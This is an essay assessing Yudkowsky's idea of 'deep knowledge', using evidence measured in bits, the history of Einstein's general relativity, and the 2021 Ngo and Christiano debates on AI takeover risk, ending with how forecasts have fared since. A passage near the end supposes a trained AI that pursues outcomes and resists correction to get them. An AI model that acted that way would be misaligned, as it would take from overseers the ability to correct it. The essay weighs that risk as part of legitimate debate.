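In *Faster Than Science* (2008), Yudkowsky claimed that when there are very many possible answers, "guessing" the right one with 10% probability takes nearly as much evidence as guessing it with 80%. He measured evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis.

Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely hypotheses is right. The odds on any one are about one to a million. Reaching a probability of 10%, or odds of one to nine, takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 111,000, which is 16.8 bits. Reaching 80%, or odds of four to one, takes evidence that multiplies the original odds by about four million, which is 21.9 bits.

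| Equally likely hypotheses | Bits to reach 10% | Bits to reach 80% | Share of the work done by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 40% |
| 1 million | 16.8 | 21.9 | 76% |
| 1 billion | 26.7 | 31.9 | 84% |

Going from 10% to 80% takes about 5.2 bits of evidence, however many hypotheses there were at the start. Yudkowsky is therefore right about very large hypothesis spaces, though "nearly" slightly overstates the case for a million hypotheses and is wrong for a hundred.

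Bits measure how well evidence separates hypotheses, which has little to do with how hard the evidence is to get. The last five bits may require an expedition to Brazil. The calculation also assumes that the person's evidence justifies the 10%, since anyone can pick an equation by rolling dice and say it has a 10% chance of being right. Shimi saw this and took the claim to be about someone whose evidence really has eliminated most of the alternatives. The calculation shows how much such a person must have learned, but not whether a particular person has learned that much.

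### Could you derive it again?

In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky proposed a way to check one's own understanding. He began with Drew McDermott's complaint that AI programmers gave their symbols suggestive names, such as HAPPINESS, and then credited the program with understanding happiness. If someone replaced the name with a random label, no one could recover the original name from the program. Yudkowsky applied the same test to his own beliefs by asking how he would regenerate a piece of knowledge if it were deleted from his mind.

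The test gets harder as more knowledge is lost. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost only the proofs. He was less sure he would notice the theorem if he had forgotten it too, and he wondered whether he could reinvent the idea of a mathematical proof. Someone who keeps asking where each piece of knowledge came from may reach what Yudkowsky called a fountain, a source from which much else can be derived. Shimi identified fountains with deep knowledge and gave the principle of least action and Noether's theorem as examples.

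The principle of least action assigns a number, the action, to every path an object might take between two points. The object takes a path where a slight change leaves the action the same, to a first approximation. For an object of mass *m*, the action is the sum over time of its kinetic energy minus its potential energy *V*. With a little calculus, the principle gives *d(mv)/dt = −dV/dx*, which is Newton's second law. If *V* is the same everywhere, the right-hand side is zero and the momentum *mv* never changes. This is a simple case of Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which links every continuous symmetry of the action to a conserved quantity. A physicist who had forgotten both Newton's law and the conservation of momentum could recover them from this principle, but would still have to find out what *V* is.

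One of the essay's readers ran into a weakness of the deletion test. When the reader's daughter asked how to solve a polynomial equation, the reader worked it out from scratch and unexpectedly arrived at the quadratic formula, but couldn't tell how much faint memories had helped. Anyone who already knows what result a derivation should reach has the same problem, including anyone who explains after the fact how Einstein's principles led to general relativity.

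#### Why Moore's law doesn't count

Shimi uses Moore's law as his example of a compressed description that isn't deep. It replaces decades of measurements with a starting figure and a doubling time, from which anyone can calculate roughly what the measurements were. He also excludes any "compression" as complicated as the pattern it is meant to capture. He wants a simpler constraint from which people can recover most of the knowledge they started with.

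Moore's law also satisfies a literal reading of that, at least for the history of chips. It fails to count as deep knowledge only because Shimi also requires a causal explanation. But his own examples don't clearly meet this requirement. The principle of least action compares whole paths, including their end points, without describing a mechanism that moves the object, and Noether's theorem is a mathematical result. A better test is how many different things people can derive from a principle and whether it still holds when conditions change. Physicists can use the principle of least action for planets, light and electric fields, as long as they put in the right energies for each, while Moore's law yields only the trend it came from.

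Shimi isn't entirely consistent about what gets compressed. At one point he calls deep knowledge "the engine of compression itself" rather than a particularly neat compression, but in his conclusion he calls it a highly compressed explanation of which hypotheses turn out right. Both descriptions can hold if they refer to different levels. General relativity compresses facts about orbits and falling bodies, while the character of physical law compresses what successful theories have in common, and a physicist can use it to find the next theory. Still, other people can read and check an explanation, which they couldn't do if the engine were a skill that nobody had written down. Yudkowsky had admitted that he couldn't convey his understanding of intelligence, so what he had in 2021 looked more like such a skill.

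#### What "simple" means

Shimi expected readers to ask for a definition of "simple". He wrote that simplicity is hard to define, but that scientists and mathematicians are usually good at spotting it if they don't fall for statements that only sound like explanations. He added that most of the checking is deriving the known results without slipping in extra assumptions.

That answer is reasonable for physics, where people can follow a derivation line by line and see what someone has added, but it is much less useful in the argument over FOOM. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he would trust his arguments about growth less if they didn't also have a simpler version, "Smart minds build even smarter minds." The slogan is short, but it fits both mild acceleration and an explosion. People who disagree about which assumptions are extra will also disagree about which theory is simple.

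### The theory that Einstein got wrong first

Shimi quoted a passage from *Einstein's Speed* in which Yudkowsky said that Einstein had reasoned in his armchair for years without making any mistake that took further experimental evidence to correct. A commenter on Shimi's essay called this false, citing a comment that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had left on Yudkowsky's essay. Aaronson wrote that Einstein took a long detour between 1913 and 1915, and came back partly because his prediction for Mercury was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky evidently replied, "Correction accepted," but Shimi had quoted the passage without the correction. Replying to the commenter, Shimi agreed that Yudkowsky probably overstated the case, but maintained that Einstein had greatly reduced the number of theories he needed to consider.

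The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 seconds of arc of this movement each century, which left astronomers with about 43 seconds that Newton's theory couldn't explain. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

*Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) recounts that Einstein had come very close to his final theory three years early. In 1912–13, while working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, he considered the equations he would publish on 4 November 1915. He wanted them to match Newton's theory for weak gravity, to conserve energy and momentum, and to let him treat the forces in a rotating frame as gravity. Because of the way he handled coordinates at the time, he thought they couldn't meet all three requirements. In June 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations,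 in what historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory.

That month Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what the new theory implied for Mercury. Their first result was 1,821 seconds a century. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, trace the error to a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large, which made the answer a hundred times too large. The theory really gave 18 seconds, less than half of what was missing. Einstein kept quiet about this and carried on with the theory for another two years. Janssen and Renn think that was perfectly rational, since 18 seconds was disappointing but didn't refute the theory as 1,800 would have.

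In September 1915 Einstein rechecked whether his equations worked in a rotating frame and found that they didn't. He had convinced himself in 1913 that they did, but only because of mistakes in his calculation, including a wrong sign. In October he discovered that his argument that the equations had to take this form was also faulty. He published new equations in November, and on the 18th he derived the full 43 seconds for Mercury. Ten days later, he listed the old figure of 18 seconds among his reasons for giving up the *Entwurf* theory. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, argues that Einstein had connected rotation and Mercury since 1913 because he used the same approximations for both. When he found the error about rotation, he concluded that his result for Mercury had the same fault.

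The commenter was therefore right about the blind alley, which lasted more than two years. The Mercury discrepancy did help bring Einstein back, but he had known about it almost from the beginning, and it wasn't enough to change his mind until he found his own mistakes. No new measurement helped him, so Yudkowsky's sentence is more accurate about further experimental evidence than about Einstein's reasoning, which it presents as flawless.

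Shimi's reply also holds up. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, says that Einstein missed the final theory late in 1912 "within a hair's breadth", and that the *Entwurf* theory already contained nearly all its essential elements. By then he had eliminated a vast number of alternatives. But as the commenter pointed out, someone who narrows thousands of theories to four and then has to guess will be wrong three times out of four. By the earlier calculation, going from a million theories to four takes about 18 bits, and singling out the right one takes only two more. Einstein took three years to get from the equations he had rejected to the right answer.

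#### The constraints that did the work

Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, makes a more serious objection to the history that Yudkowsky and Shimi relied on. Einstein said he was guided by a few striking principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and Mach's principle, which attributes a body's inertia to the other masses in the universe. Norton argues that these principles could not have produced general relativity by themselves, and that most of them don't hold in the finished theory. For example, the theory doesn't implement Mach's principle, which Einstein eventually abandoned. Norton gives more of the credit to ordinary requirements, such as conserving energy and momentum and agreeing with Newton where Newton was right.

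Yudkowsky mentioned the conservation laws but gave much more space to the thought experiment about the closed room. If Norton is right, Einstein's most reliable constraints were those physicists had tested repeatedly. That supports Shimi's view that constraints guided the search, but it gives less reason to hope that a principle that merely seems compelling could do the same.

Even a true and very useful principle can mislead someone who is wrong about what it rules out. In 1914 Einstein found a connection between the symmetries of his equations and the conservation of energy and momentum, a special case of what Noether later proved. He mistakenly concluded that conservation forced him to limit the coordinate systems in which his equations held, and this limit ruled out the kind of equations he needed. The same could happen to someone who uses a true principle about intelligence to reject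 a whole class of alignment proposals.

Einstein's confidence didn't show which of the two theories was right. In spring 1915 the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita sent him objections to the *Entwurf* theory, and Einstein replied that the exchange had left him more firmly convinced that it was right. The *Entwurf* theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, about half the 1.7 seconds that the final theory predicted, so an accurate eclipse measurement in 1914 would have counted against him. Yudkowsky's argument about Einstein's arrogance works only for someone who has found the right equations, and a physicist can't use it to determine whether he is in Einstein's position in 1914 or in 1919.

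Simplicity wouldn't have settled the matter either. In 1913 the physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a rival theory that was simpler than Einstein's *Entwurf* theory and closer to special relativity. Neither could explain Mercury's orbit, and Weinstein says that, on the evidence available before 1915, nobody could have chosen between the two theories, both of which turned out to be wrong.

### Remembering the winners

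Hanson objected to *Einstein's Arrogance* in the comments. He wrote that most theorists wrongly believe they have the right theory, so Einstein may have followed the same process and just been lucky. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky acknowledged part of this problem, warning that history records whoever reached the truth first and that armchair reasoning has often failed. But he didn't think luck could be the whole explanation, because there are too many possible theories and Einstein had succeeded several times in a row.

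He is right that pure luck is very unlikely. If a thousand physicists each picked one of a million theories at random, the chance that any of them picked the right one would be only about 0.1%. But if principles they all shared had already cut the million to a thousand, the chance would be about 63%. To later generations, the winner would seem to have searched through all million theories alone, when half of the 20 bits came from the shared principles and the rest from the number of people guessing. Far fewer than a thousand people were working on gravity in 1913, and repeated success is good evidence of skill, but a fair count of Einstein's attempts has to include the failures.

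Einstein's best-known failure was his attempt to combine gravity and electromagnetism in a unified field theory. It took up much of the second half of his career, and as Begun (2015) recounts, he never succeeded. He had an even better record by then, and he was again relying on his sense of what a law of nature should look like. One reader of *Einstein's Speed* defended the attempt, arguing that Einstein lacked discoveries in quantum theory that physicists made only in the 1940s. That may well be true, but it means that someone who infers the next law from the known ones can fail because too few are known, and may have no way of noticing.

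Einstein had also changed his method. He later insisted that he could only have found the equations of general relativity through a purely formal principle. Janssen and Renn call this highly misleading as history, and think it served mainly to justify his approach to the unified theory. In 1915 he had needed mathematics to give his equations enough symmetry, and physics to ensure they conserved energy and momentum. His later failure is therefore evidence mostly against trusting mathematical form alone. Their account also implies that Einstein was wrong about which constraints had led him to general relativity, even though he was very well placed to know.

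## Whether deep knowledge can be tested, and how it has fared since 2021

In 2008 Hanson told Yudkowsky that if he couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed to connect them to some other data. Ngo and Christiano made similar demands in 2021. Einstein's theory had at least been tested by observing an eclipse, and they wanted to know what evidence could count for or against Yudkowsky's claims about AI early enough to matter.

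### The demand for predictions

On 14 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky spent most of an hour discussing what expected utility theory had predicted. Ngo asked whether its successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, since creatures that evolution had shaped to run around the savanna had also gone to the Moon. Ngo said he wanted successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that these were rare because people had already reached the theory's deep predictions by shallower routes. He compared the theory with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic who learns that this means orgasms calls it common sense. But Yudkowsky argued that without an evolutionary explanation, people might as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

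Similarly, he said, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them making it. Ngo answered that any theory can fit familiar facts and also make claims nobody can check yet. People easily overestimate how much their existing data favours an elegant theory, and he thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against this.

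Yudkowsky was right that old evidence can support a theory. Einstein derived the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit decades after astronomers had discovered it. But that was a precise number that rival theories couldn't produce, whereas almost any theory of human behaviour allows for people wanting some things more than others.

Yudkowsky also said there are only two major data points on general optimisation: natural selection and humans. He said people who refuse to reason from them will rely on unstated theories instead. Ngo thought having so few cases made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about them. Yudkowsky said he was not claiming the certainty of thermodynamics, and compared himself to someone lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north but doesn't walk with the confidence of someone holding a map.

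He did offer one advance prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply the two when its plans compete for resources. Researchers can look for this in trained systems, though the words "tend" and "roughly" mean that many different results would fit the prediction.

In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any, and said his model didn't imply that he should have known what AI would be able to do. Yet he applied Ngo's standard to the AI researcher Dario Amodei, counting GPT-3 as some evidence for Amodei's views because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it.

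Christiano had a more specific complaint. He had written an essay arguing that AI would transform the economy over several years before any sudden leap. Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of people who believed this had been caught unprepared by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. In their published exchange afterwards, Christiano said that anyone who talks like this must be making some kind of prediction. He himself predicted that there would be bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and that they would speed up programming a great deal before the end. Yudkowsky expected jumps in ability too, and asked what Christiano predicted differently. He said his more confident claims were about what happens once AI is well above human level. Christiano complained that this meant "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", so he couldn't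 tell what Yudkowsky's view ruled out.

Shimi thought Christiano was asking for the wrong thing, since deep knowledge is mainly for saying what can't work. He later pointed out that such claims can still be tested, because anyone who does the supposedly impossible thing refutes them. That defence only helps if someone could do it while there is still time to learn from it.

### How to tell that a theory applies

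Shimi had joined the argument before he published his essay, in the comments on the second Ngo transcript. He thought Ngo was asking a fair question about method, and that Yudkowsky kept answering as if Ngo wanted a show of humility. He returned to the barriers around P versus NP, which complexity theorists have written down so that anyone can try to break them. Yudkowsky seemed able to tell quickly that an alignment proposal would fail, but other people couldn't test his judgement until he made its basis explicit.

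The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the kind of advance prediction that Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn molecule A into molecule B and back, because their surroundings sometimes contain more A and sometimes more B. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so Wentworth predicted that a cell will suppress one of them. More generally, he predicted that at any moment one can assign values to all molecules, including those that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

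Suppose A and B are worth *a* and *b*, and each reaction also uses energy worth *e*. If the cell turns A into B, then *a + e* can't be more than *b*. If it also turns B into A, then *b + e* can't be more than *a*. Adding these gives *2e ≤ 0*, which is impossible if energy is worth anything. A cell that ran both reactions for no benefit would therefore contradict the prediction.

Wentworth had seen no experimental results on this. He expected some exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. If a cell seemed to be wasting energy, he would look for a hidden use. Shimi objected that this sounded as though a failed prediction wouldn't count against the theory. Wentworth replied that failure to find a hidden use would count heavily against the theory. Ngo called this a very useful example. But it's hard to say when someone has looked long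 enough, and success with bacteria wouldn't show that training has the same effect on a neural network as billions of years of evolution had on cells.

A commenter called Vaniver reasoned similarly about thermodynamics. If someone built an engine that appeared to beat the theoretical limit on efficiency, Vaniver would first suspect a hidden energy source, though enough such engines might eventually persuade Vaniver that the limit was wrong. Another commenter, dxu, argued that some theories deserve this much trust because they follow from more basic facts. Conservation of energy follows from a symmetry of physical law, so nobody can reject it without revising other parts of physics. dxu therefore thought a critic of Yudkowsky's comparison between evolution and AI had to identify a difference between the two and show that it undermined his conclusion. Asking why the theory had made so few predictions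 seemed to dxu like a way to avoid that work.

Ngo objected that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. People who accepted a deep theory linking AGI and evolution on those terms would also have to accept one linking AGI and capitalism. When another commenter suggested that counterexamples would quickly expose the capitalism theory, Ngo pointed out that its supporters could explain them away. If AGI killed everyone, they could call that the latest stage in capitalism's growing destructiveness. His reply to dxu is persuasive, because Yudkowsky had not shown that his conclusions about AI follow from anything as secure as the symmetries of physics.

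Shimi then suggested asking whether a theory applies to the domain in question, rather than whether it is true. Addition isn't false, but it's the wrong tool for operations where the order matters. Evolution could likewise be a fine theory of living things but a poor guide to systems that people build by other means. Vaniver agreed that it was reasonable to ask how one could tell that a theory was relevant to a new domain, but asking what it predicted seemed to him the wrong approach. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he told Ngo to ask how we know that AI ends up resembling the abstraction, rather than whether the abstraction is powerful. Nobody, he said, should have asked Newton to prove that calculus was impressive.

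Ngo still wanted to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to apply at all. When Yudkowsky said that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that something followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. Like people who ask each other to bet, he wanted predictions so that he could tell a definite idea from an evocative metaphor. The question about domains is an improvement, because mathematics can't be refuted by experiment but can easily be misapplied. Answering it still takes predictions, though, because the usual way to show that a theory applies somewhere new is to predict something there.

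#### Scale came before self-improvement

Yudkowsky had already run into the problem of domains. In his debate with Hanson he had concentrated on AI that improves itself. He admitted to Ngo that he had missed a more boring route to powerful AI, which was running 10,000 specialised chips on a problem and making progress that way. He thought his old arguments had been about the wrong subject, not that they were false. They were about how an already capable AI could go much further, and AI had first advanced in another way.

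Ngo replied that such an argument usually relies on the unstated premise that nothing else will come along and make the abstraction much less relevant. If that premise is false, the argument is incorrect, rather than correct but about the wrong subject. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

Ngo's point also applies to consequentialism. Someone can correctly believe that an AI which pursues outcomes hard enough is very dangerous, but misjudge how much else will happen before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprising revolution might come before AGI, but objected to expecting one that brought a particular benefit. His objection is fair, but the possibility of an unspecified revolution should still make people less confident about which theory will matter. Yudkowsky put the chance that what he called a miracle would save humanity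 at less than 10%, largely because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one.

### "Trust me" and a three-step check

One reader of Shimi's essay thought the debates amounted to "Trust me", since Yudkowsky appealed to homework he couldn't assign. The reader would give him some credit for being clever and for having been right before, but no more. Einstein would have deserved the same limited trust if he had announced relativity and refused to show his working.

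Shimi had reacted the same way, but after rereading Yudkowsky's old essays he thought they explained enough to make a check possible. The check would be to identify the successful hypotheses Yudkowsky was compressing, see whether they could be derived again from the causal process he proposed, and then see whether the resulting constraint ruled out much in other problems. Shimi admitted that this was a lot of work, but he thought deciding it wasn't worth the time was different from saying there was no way to check.

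He didn't apply the check to expected utility theory. It's fairly easy to find successes for the theory to compress, since it covers many cases in which people, animals and algorithms divide limited resources between competing aims. One commenter suggested reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much expected reward as possible, as another example. Ngo found that helpful, but wanted to think about how much it supported Yudkowsky's uses of the theory.

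Rederiving those successes works well in simple cases. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and three fewer pennies. Yudkowsky had suggested that people practise finding such exploits, and ruling them out goes a long way towards making preferences consistent. But Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money out of honour, and Yudkowsky thought an observer might see even honour as a way of steering towards some destination. If the observer may choose the destination after watching the behaviour, very little behaviour contradicts the theory.

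The check is hardest to pass for the constraint on AI. Wentworth pointed out that making consistent trade-offs and pursuing outcomes are separate properties. A system with plenty of resources could pursue a goal wastefully, and something could have consistent values without pursuing anything. So even if researchers found that a trained AI made consistent trade-offs, they would still need to show that it cared about outcomes in the wider world and would resist correction to get them. Another commenter doubted that step because some people seem to care more about helping a particular person than about any outcome of their own, and wondered why a trained AI couldn't be like them.

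### The record since 2021

The argument about Moore's law implied that research should accelerate once machines do it. Nobody can fully test this yet, because the argument was about machines replacing the engineers altogether, and people still do part of the work. While people remain the bottleneck, a modest gain in speed, or none, is compatible with the argument.

We may learn sooner how suddenly the change comes. In 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that AI mediocre at improving itself might appear only a month, or even an hour, before AI that was great at it. Christiano also expected fast change, but he thought AI would first double the pace of research, then perhaps double it again within six months and again within three. If AI makes research moderately faster for a year or more before it replaces the researchers, that will favour Christiano's view.

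Mathematics is a more awkward case for Shimi's reading. In their first discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out "very very little". He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He doubted that people could get dangerous things right on the first try, before easier technologies killed them. By contrast, no textbook from the future would let anyone build a perpetual motion machine, because thermodynamics rules it out. Yudkowsky's constraint seems to be mostly about what people are likely to manage with the methods they have, and only partly about what intelligence allows.

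In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement, which said the model had worked within the human time limits, without tools or the internet. Ngo could cite this as dramatic progress in mathematics that has killed nobody. But he had imagined a theorem prover with no goals outside mathematics, and OpenAI said it had not used a narrow method designed for the task. Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars would suggest that a model with this ability has other abilities too.

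Yudkowsky can also say that he never ruled such progress out. He had told Ngo that a shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, another famous problem in number theory, by memorising huge numbers of patterns and searching deeply. But he later suspected that systems trained this way, without much general intelligence, would be worse at science than a village idiot. An AI that makes original discoveries in mathematics without causing a disaster is awkward for him. Either he underestimated what systems without much general intelligence could do, or the AI has the deeper kind of intelligence and he was too worried about systems trained mainly on mathematics that reach Einstein's level. He could still reply that the danger begins at a higher level of capability, but he would then have to say which level.

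Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. After OpenAI's announcement, a commenter on the bet reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

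Since Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, Yudkowsky won one bit of credit. Christiano had said that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise in AI ability, from 30% to perhaps 50%, but by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the 2025 models solved the easy and medium problems and failed the one "brutal" one. Christiano had also warned that the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Yudkowsky had the better forecast on this question, but that is little evidence for or against his reasons for expecting catastrophe.

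Yudkowsky's prediction about investment has held up less well. Christiano predicted that the AI industry would attract trillions of dollars of investment, mostly in the hope of future profit, and probably have trillions in revenue too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected regulation to stop AI from earning enough to attract such sums. The big technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on AI. AI companies are not earning trillions, so Christiano's scenario hasn't fully arrived, but events have moved a long way towards one of the few outcomes that Yudkowsky said his model excluded.

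In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the path to superintelligence and its timing as hard to predict, but the outcome of building it with anything like present methods as easy to predict. An outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. For example, anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, even without knowing which moves they will play. But that prediction rests on a long record of games, and no such record exists for superintelligences.

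The division also invites the charge that the case is unfalsifiable. Christiano came close to making this charge when he couldn't find anything that Yudkowsky's model prohibited before the end. Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because the book's central claim would be false if people used present methods to build an AI far more capable than themselves and it left them alive and in control. But nobody can run this test without taking the risk that the book warns about.
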